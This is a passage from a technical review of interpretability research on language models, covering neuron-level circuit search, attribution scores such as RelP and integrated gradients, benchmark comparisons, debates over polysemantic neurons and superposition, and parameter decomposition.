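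Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit ablated. If it is 3.6 when only the circuit runs and 0.4 when only the other units run, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. If the other units could also produce the full behaviour on their own, both numbers could be close to 1. Completeness can therefore reveal redundancy that faithfulness does not.

The search scores units one at a time, but both tests ablate many units together. The evidence that a group works comes from these joint ablations, not from the scores.

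### Which numbers count as neurons?

Earlier searches suggested that circuits made of neurons were large. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reported that it took roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half of the agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. About 100 learned features recovered most of it. These features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. This contrast made neurons seem a poor unit for describing what a model does.

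Arora and colleagues trace much of the contrast to what earlier work counted as a neuron. That work used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, and each entry mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, circuits with similar faithfulness were about 100 times smaller, even though there are more activations than output entries to choose from. They found a similar reduction in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

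They explain this with the rotation argument, in which the non-linear function ties the computation to individual activations. Nothing similar ties it to individual output entries, so a single signal in the model may be spread over thousands of them.

### RelP: scoring neurons with a simplified copy of the model

With integrated gradients as the score, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. A different score, RelP (short for relevance patching), closed the remaining gap. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time. For a unit with activation $v$,

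$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{simple}}}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the sentence, $x'$ is its twin, and $m_{\text{simple}}$ is the logit gap in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on $x$ but treats several quantities as constants when computing slopes. These are the factor that rescales the residual stream, the proportions in which each head attends to tokens, and the factor between 0 and 1 inside the Swish function.

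A gated neuron still multiplies two readings, so RelP also halves the slope that passes through the product. Suppose both readings equal an input of 2. The Swish factor is then 0.88, so the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 2 ≈ 3.5.

| Estimate of the input's contribution | Value |
|---|---|
| Input × ordinary slope | 7.9 |
| Input × slope with the Swish factor held constant | 7.0 |
| The same, halved | 3.5 |

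The ordinary slope is more than double the true figure, mostly because it counts the input once through each reading. The halving makes the scores passed back through each layer add up to the right total. Without this correction, errors would compound across the dozens of gated layers in a deep model. RelP scores all the units in one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study.

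With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. Circuits made of neurons were also smaller than circuits made of the alternatives when the search used only the original sentences, without their twins. This matters for behaviours whose sentences have no obvious twins.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the scores on the John-and-Mary task. They replaced each MLP layer's output at each position with its output on a prompt with the names swapped, and compared the resulting change with the estimated one. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. RelP's advantage was smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

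RelP achieves this by ignoring some of the ways neurons act. If a neuron changes where a later head attends, RelP doesn't count that effect, because the attention proportions are constants in the simplified copy. Entropy neurons, which act almost entirely by changing the rescaling factor, should score close to zero. Arora and colleagues ran their ablations on the unmodified model, so the success of the grammar circuit doesn't depend on these simplifications being accurate. But a RelP search could miss neurons that act through attention or rescaling, even on a task where they matter.

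### What is in a grammar circuit?

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit found with integrated gradients for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". The highest-scoring neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to plural nouns. At the last word before the verb, the top five are all in the last three layers and respond to things like pronouns and forms of "be". The circuit therefore contains some neurons that detect whether the subject is plural and others that determine the form of the verb, which is consistent with the claim about layers.

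The neurons in a 200-neuron circuit also differ greatly in importance. At the last word, scores fall from 0.52 for the top neuron to 0.25 for the fifth, and many others score below 0.05.

The links between neurons are harder to summarise than the neurons themselves, and a list of neurons leaves out most of what defines a circuit. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the influence of each neuron on each later one, and kept the strongest links. They needed about 100,000 links to reach just over 80% faithfulness.

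### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task that requires combining two facts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had used learned features to find both steps in a different model.

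For the Dallas question, the search kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens, leaving out 12 neurons that were active in every task. It returned 257 neurons. From these, the researchers picked by hand the 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most relevant, and grouped them into six clusters.

| Cluster | Neurons | Layers (numbered 0 to 31) |
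|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

Few of these neurons match the name of their cluster exactly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". So the cluster names are only rough summaries, and a neuron's role here depends partly on which other neurons are active.

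To test the clusters' names, Arora and colleagues steered each cluster by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capitals of other states instead. We would expect this if those two neurons carry the intermediate step and other neurons retrieve the capital of whichever state the two indicate.

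Changing one neuron was enough to disrupt the second step. For most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This counts against the view that only groups matter, but the neuron's effect still depends on other neurons. It determines whether the model gives a capital, and the "Texas" neurons help determine which one.

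The steering results are more convincing than the cluster names, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for their meaningful descriptions. The six-step story leaves out the other 234, which also passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Addition problems with numbers below 100 showed similar structure. For every possible last digit of the answer, at least one neuron's attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. Given one sum that ended in the digit and one that didn't, the score could be used to identify which was which at least 90% of the time.

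### Why can separate scores find a good group?

All these groups were found by scoring neurons individually and keeping those with the highest scores. This can work even though, as shown earlier, separate effects often don't add up, because selecting a group requires much less accurate scores than predicting its joint effect. In the invented "social security" example, the two neurons' scores added up to twice their joint effect, but a search that keeps the top two neurons still finds both.

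As with the AND and OR gates described earlier, such a search handles conjunctions well but can miss redundant parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a common form of redundancy inside attention heads. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens with a value of 1, and none to a third token with a value of 0, so its output is 1. If we remove its attention to one of the first two tokens, the other receives all the attention, because the proportions must still sum to 1, and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if we remove its attention to both.

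Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for such attention scores is close to zero, so a search that relies on it underestimates the importance of whatever produced them. Their method makes the attention weights more even when it computes gradients. This brings in tokens with different values, and the result approximates the effect of removing several attention scores together. The method improved on existing ones in a standard comparison, which suggests that interactions between attention scores distort ordinary rankings.

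*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests search methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are choosing a name in sentences like the John-and-Mary one, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school-level science questions. The models include GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. The units are usually the links between attention heads and whole MLP layers, and each ablation replaces a unit's value with the one from a related prompt.

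To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the links to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - f(C_k)\bigr|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the links. Better results have a higher CPR and a lower CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model do a task well, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

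Ablating each link and measuring the effect exactly does not always give the best ranking. On the name task, this method worked very well in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but in Qwen 2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, compared with 0.01 for one version of integrated gradients and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They add that the effect of ablating one link may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many together. But a method that learned which links to keep by ablating many at once wasn't the best performer either, so taking combinations into account does not guarantee a better circuit.

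RelP's advantage also depends on the type of unit. For links between large components in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP and ordinary gradients had the same average CMD, 0.08.

Scoring links separately fails most clearly on a task that involves copying random words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size from two searches. One ranked every link separately with a version of integrated gradients. The other, ACDC, removed links one at a time and measured the effect of each removal in the circuit that remained. In models with more than 160 million weights, circuits from the separate ranking kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while those from ACDC kept 79–99%.

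Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that links chosen separately can form disconnected pieces. A high-scoring link into a head is useless if the search drops every link out of it. This may be why separate scores work better for neurons than for links. In the agreement experiment, keeping a neuron also kept all its connections to the other chosen neurons, so the search did not have to build a working path link by link.

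### Matryoshka attribution: learning one ordering

If separate scores are useful but unreliable for selecting groups, we could train the scores directly for that purpose. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues introduced a method for this called Matryoshka attribution, after the nesting Russian dolls. It learns a single ranking of a model's units, in which the top ten are meant to form a good circuit of ten, the top hundred a good circuit of a hundred, and so on.

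Every unit starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget $k$, the number of units to keep, and gives unit $i$ a weight of

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $s_i$ is the unit's score, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is a shift that makes the weights add up to the budget. A unit with a weight of 0.7 passes on 70% of its normal value and 30% of its value on a related prompt. The method then measures how well the model still does the task and adjusts all the scores slightly to improve the result.

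Three units with scores of 2, 0 and −2 would get these weights:

| Budget | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Every weight rises with the budget, so a larger circuit always contains the smaller ones. Because the budget changes at every step, one training run covers all circuit sizes. Older methods of this type required training a separate set of weights for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation in this study.

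The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start, all scores are equal, so every unit has the same weight, $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of units. Drawing budgets at random moves all the units together along a straight path from the related prompt to the original one. Integrated gradients averages slopes along this path, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the average first training step gives a version of the same scores. Later steps differ because some units then have higher weights than others, so each unit's score depends on how useful it is alongside the units that currently rank above it.

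The result is still one number per unit, and no single ordering can describe every interaction. Suppose neuron A alone recovers 60% of a behaviour, while B and C recover all of it together and nothing separately. The best single neuron is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ordering can give both. When two neurons are redundant, the second adds nothing once the first is present, so a good ordering puts one near the top and the other near the bottom, and a group taken from the top of the list leaves out the backup.

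Conflicts like the one between A and the pair B and C may be rare in practice. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues used two older methods that choose a circuit separately for each size, the smaller circuits were almost entirely contained in the larger ones.

On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 when it scored links, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so both methods find circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. One way to do this is to leave out parts that oppose the right answer, such as the negative heads in the name circuit. The scores therefore show that a method can find parts that promote a behaviour, but not that the circuit works like the original model.

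CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% of the links make up half of its range, which is why even a random ordering scores about 0.25. Arora, Acharya and colleagues added a measure called compactness, which takes the share of prompts on which the circuit still favours the right answer and gives much more weight to small circuits. By this measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the units. Where it was behind, drawing small budgets more often during training could put it ahead, though this lowered CPR somewhat. The advance is real but smaller than the gap between 5.6 and 1.95 suggests.

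The method also traced a trained behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to about 1% of the model's weights. This qualifies the argument against parameter-level attribution, because a ranking of parameters identified a small part of the model that mattered much more for one behaviour than for others. But each score covered a row of thousands of weights, such as one of a neuron's reading vectors, and the method learned the scores by testing many rows in combination. One per cent of this model is also about 80 million weights. The result supports ranking parameters in meaningful blocks more than it supports scoring each weight on its own.

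### Different circuits, same computation

A search returns one circuit, but another may work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 searches for the same behaviour across five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. They searched separately on rare words, common words, two groups in between, and a mixture, and ran each search three times with new samples.

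The overlap between two circuits is their intersection over union, as in the work on safety regions. For repeated searches with words from the same group, the overlap was about 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. For searches with words from different groups, it was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Someone who compared only the lists of links might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

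Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the circuits do and found no reliable evidence that models use different mechanisms to copy different groups of words. Links that appeared for only one group improved copying for the other groups 81–97% as much as for their own. In the four larger models, the links shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to switch between copying and answering from memory, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

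The work on safety regions lacked an experiment like this one. The circuits differ, but the researchers tested each one on the other conditions and found them largely interchangeable, though not equally accurate. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words copied more common words with 92% accuracy, while those found with more common words copied rarer ones with 72% accuracy. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the links in the others.

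A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same general pattern, so we should not assume that the 200 neurons in Llama are the only possible agreement circuit. But their completeness is near zero, meaning that the behaviour nearly disappears when they are ablated, so a circuit that avoided all of them is unlikely to work in the intact model. Similarly, removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. The alternative circuits seem to share a core set of components and differ in the rest.

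How researchers test a circuit affects whether they notice this. Many studies keep every link that leaves a selected part, including links that the search rejected. In the copying experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected links. The 200-neuron result also comes from a test that kept the rejected links. Such a test is reasonable for a claim about which neurons are sufficient, but it gives little information about which connections are sufficient.

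### Circuits in random networks

A search can also return a convincing circuit where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

The paper repeats the exercise with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it finds internal activity that appears to track whether a review is positive, and a simple classifier predicts this better than one would expect from an untrained network. A standard correction for running many tests removes the correlations, but spurious circuits are harder to rule out. The paper cites exhaustive searches of very small networks, which found many incompatible explanations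 of the same behaviour, even when the weights were random.

The paper attributes the problem for circuits mainly to overdetermination, where several separate mechanisms are each sufficient for a behaviour. If several explanations all pass an ablation test, ablating more units in the same way won't show which one is right. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions and running the same search on a randomised version of the network to see how good a result the method can produce there.

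A high faithfulness score alone is weak evidence for a circuit, because faithfulness is a ratio. In a random network, the gap between "have" and "has" might be only 0.01, and a circuit that reproduced that gap would score a perfect 1. The evidence for the agreement circuit is stronger, because Llama does prefer the right verb and the circuit works on sentences that the search did not use. The explanation of the Dallas example depends more on interpretation. Its best support is that suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, which suppressing an arbitrary set of neurons would be unlikely to do.

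## What studies of single neurons show about groups

Some of the neurons in the Dallas circuit were hard to name, such as the "say Austin" neuron, which responds to words ending in "un". Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things. When such a neuron is active, we can't tell what the model has detected without looking at other neurons too. For a long time, this was a main reason for thinking that single neurons are the wrong unit. In late 2026, three studies argued that most neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had assumed.

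### Why researchers turned to learned features

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

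The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. A model can give each concept its own pattern of activations:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can read a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pattern and adding the products. When only "violin" is present, its reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the other two readings are −0.5. If the later neuron sets negative readings to zero, its output is correct. When "dog" and "violin" are both present, each reading is only 0.5, so the arrangement suits concepts that rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction, describes a small network that Anthropic trained to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

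Both neurons in the table are polysemantic, and "violin" depends on both. Removing neuron 1 lowers the "violin" reading by 0.25, removing neuron 2 lowers it by 0.75, and removing both lowers it by 1. Superposition therefore supports the unit claim, but it is not evidence against additivity in this simple case, because the effects add up exactly.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If a model represented two concepts with the patterns (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) across two neurons, both neurons would respond to both concepts even though there are enough neurons to give each concept its own.

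Concepts may be patterns over many neurons. To find such patterns, researchers train sparse autoencoders or transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It has many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons, and only a few features are active on any token. The drawback is that researchers then study the substitute instead of the model.

### Did researchers misread superposition?

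In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in a spare combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata, who is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure needed for this kind of storage.

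The last layer of InceptionV1 was also famously hard to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions each covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, instead of several unrelated ones. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, because having fewer neurons should have forced more unrelated concepts to share each neuron.

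Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

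Counting poles instead of neurons matters for gated models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, explain that each pole of a gated neuron responds to its own direction in the residual stream. When the gate is well open, the activation is close to the product of the neuron's two readings, $p = x \cdot g_u$ and $q = x \cdot v_u$, and

$$pq = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2\right]$$

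The activation is therefore strongly positive when the stream points along $g_u + v_u$ and strongly negative when it points along $g_u - v_u$. These directions are roughly at right angles, so the two poles can detect quite different things, but both use the same reading and writing weights. Even if each pole had only one job, the score for one of those weights, averaged over a sample of text, could mix the two jobs.

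### Sparse activity in a large model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

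They then asked how many jobs a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts of the model use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. Two very different passages can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. This finding makes single neurons look simpler, but the method identifies a neuron's job by its connections to other neurons.

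AI agents also experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these values back after ablating the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.
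- A model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge would find 95 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag 4,995 other passages. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a vague description such as "geography" may rule out most of it. The simulation is a stricter test, since the values have to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use. Tigges and colleagues say their results are strongest for extreme activations, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

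*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a direct reply to the sparsity result. The original experiment did not alter the shared expert, an MLP that runs on every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

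| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers depend on choosing neurons by activation strength, and a better selection method might need fewer. But a sparse set can still contain many neurons. Even the original experiment kept 320 neurons in every layer for each token, plus the shared expert.

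The numbers are also compatible with the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, because that circuit only had to preserve the preference for one verb form over another, while the other neurons kept their average activations. Here, the remaining neurons have to preserve the whole prediction while the others are set to zero.

The neurons may look selective partly because of how tokens are divided among experts, since a neuron that receives only one kind of token will seem to have a narrow function. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The reply does not include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

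### Reading what a neuron writes

Most studies of polysemantic neurons have examined what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what these neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) produced a database of automatic descriptions of when each neuron in the model is active. A description of this neuron from the database doesn't mention "John".

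To interpret a writing vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a vector $h$ in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ will eventually promote. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the formula:

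$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\bigr)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the stream after the last layer, averaged over many prompts and token positions. The formula then rescales the result, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and converts the logits to probabilities. The output includes the average response of later layers, which a direct effect leaves out.

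Shone and Dunlap report three findings. First, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does, because a mixture of inputs need not produce a mixture of outputs. But the J-lens describes contributions only in words from the model's vocabulary, so it may miss one that no word captures. It is also a poor tool for studying entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence without favouring particular words.

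The second finding was tested by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so we can compare outputs related to "Paris" from neurons at different depths. This weakens one objection to ranking neurons from different layers together, but not the objection that the neurons have different roles, such as enrichment and depletion.

The third finding is that Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. This is quite different from finding about four knowledge neurons per fact, and it supports the unit claim. The evidence is more convincing because Shone and Dunlap argue in favour of studying single neurons.

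### What learned features still offer

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons inside 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers, neuron features typically accounted for around half of all feature activations or more, and for 83% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In early layers of two models they examined in detail, neuron features accounted for almost none.

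They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the million features in the largest transcoder, only about 22,000 recurred in the second run. The MLP layer has 20,480 neuron poles, and about half of the recurring features were neuron features. The transcoder's remaining features also did little to match how the real layer responds to small changes in its input. Because most features changed between runs, transcoders have the same reproducibility problem as the safety regions discussed earlier.

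But transcoders do capture some things that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 1,500 two-word phrases and found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost 0% for the neuron. (In a mixture-of-experts Gemma model, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.) Neurons also scored well below transcoder features on an automated interpretability test when it included weaker activations instead of only the strongest.

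In another case, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Layer 22 had no neuron dedicated to the colour, but three polysemantic neurons activated. Transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons had a clearer meaning, as defenders of learned features would expect. This is a small example of a group that carries a concept none of its members represents clearly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model uses the features for colours and phrases, since a transcoder can represent a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use.

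Other work from 2026 also finds polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) writes separate explanations for the different patterns that activate a neuron, and these predict activations better than a single explanation does. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into more specific subunits. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, one neuron responded to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. Neither web styling nor conversational prose is an obvious extension of the other, which weakens a reply Cammarata could make, that such responses are offshoots of one original job.

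Training can also make neurons much easier to interpret, which suggests that ordinary neurons are not already almost perfectly clean. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to pick out new passages that activated it. Accuracy was 86.6% for a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. This was a 43% relative improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%. Guessing would score 50%. Part of the gap may reflect a weak method of description, since Tigges and colleagues let agents run experiments before writing their descriptions.

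testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the Goodfire results depend on which texts the researchers used. Ordinary text may activate neurons in ordinary ways, while safety researchers often care about unusual situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. If a neuron's role changes there, a description that works on 95% of familiar passages could fail where it is most needed.

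Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models use superposition to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because doing it everywhere would cause too much interference and the stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 entries, so their writing vectors have to overlap. If this is right, each neuron could have one clear job even though later neurons receive a mixture of many outputs.

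Overlapping outputs are harmless only if later layers treat the sum of two vectors as the sum of their meanings. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that they don't have to. Hewitt trained two steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Each worked for its own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. A single vector could also steer the model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt deliberately trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that such effects are possible, but not that neuron outputs usually combine like this. Still, knowing what each neuron means on its own doesn't guarantee that we can predict what several will do together.

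### Understanding a neuron and depending on it

The unit claim depends more on whether one neuron is enough for a behaviour than on whether we can understand that neuron, which is what much of this dispute is about. Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.15 to the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "London", and nothing else affects the gap. We could describe each one perfectly as "adds Paris". The gap is 6, so if these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Paris" is 99.75%. Removing one neuron lowers this to 99.71%. Even if we reverse the neurons' contributions instead of removing them, we have to reverse 21 before "London" becomes more likely than "Paris".

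In this example, each neuron is easy to understand and none matters much alone. Their effects on the gap are exactly additive, so scoring the neurons separately would find all 40. Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts fits the first part of this description, though real neurons may also interact.

Llama 3.1 8B does addition with a group of neurons whose individual activation patterns help explain the calculation. Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose activations vary periodically as the numbers change. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in transcoders, and ablating these features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

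In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the writing vectors of single neurons steered models about as well as vectors trained for the purpose. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword searches but were usually less accurate than trained classifiers. The steering results show that adding enough of a neuron's direction can produce a behaviour. In normal use, however, the model may produce the same behaviour through small contributions from many neurons that write in similar directions.

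A super weight is indispensable, but we can explain its effect only by describing the neuron, the rescaling and the attention heads that depend on it. For ordinary weights, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role on their own in models trained to have mostly zero weights, but close to none did in standard dense models. So the recent evidence for readable neurons doesn't extend to the individual weights inside them, at least in the dense models that most people use.

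## Splitting the weights into parts that act together

The evidence against parameter-level attribution is mostly evidence against scoring single weights. We can accept all of it and still study a model through its weights by choosing a larger unit. If we list all of a model's weights as one vector, a pattern of values across many weights is a direction in that vector space. A direction can span many neurons, several attention heads and more than one layer, so in principle it can match a whole circuit.

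Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector of weights implements the fact, even though neurons in several layers may carry it. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output when the model uses the fact. On other inputs, we could subtract the vector from the model without changing the output.

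### From gradient scores to random ablation

Braun and colleagues developed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the model's weights $\theta$ into components that must add up to the original weights, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$. They call this requirement faithfulness, a term that for circuits refers to behaviour rather than weights. The model should also need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within a layer.

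For each input, the method scores the components using gradients and runs the model with only the $k$ highest-scoring ones. It then adjusts the components so that the output matches the original model's.

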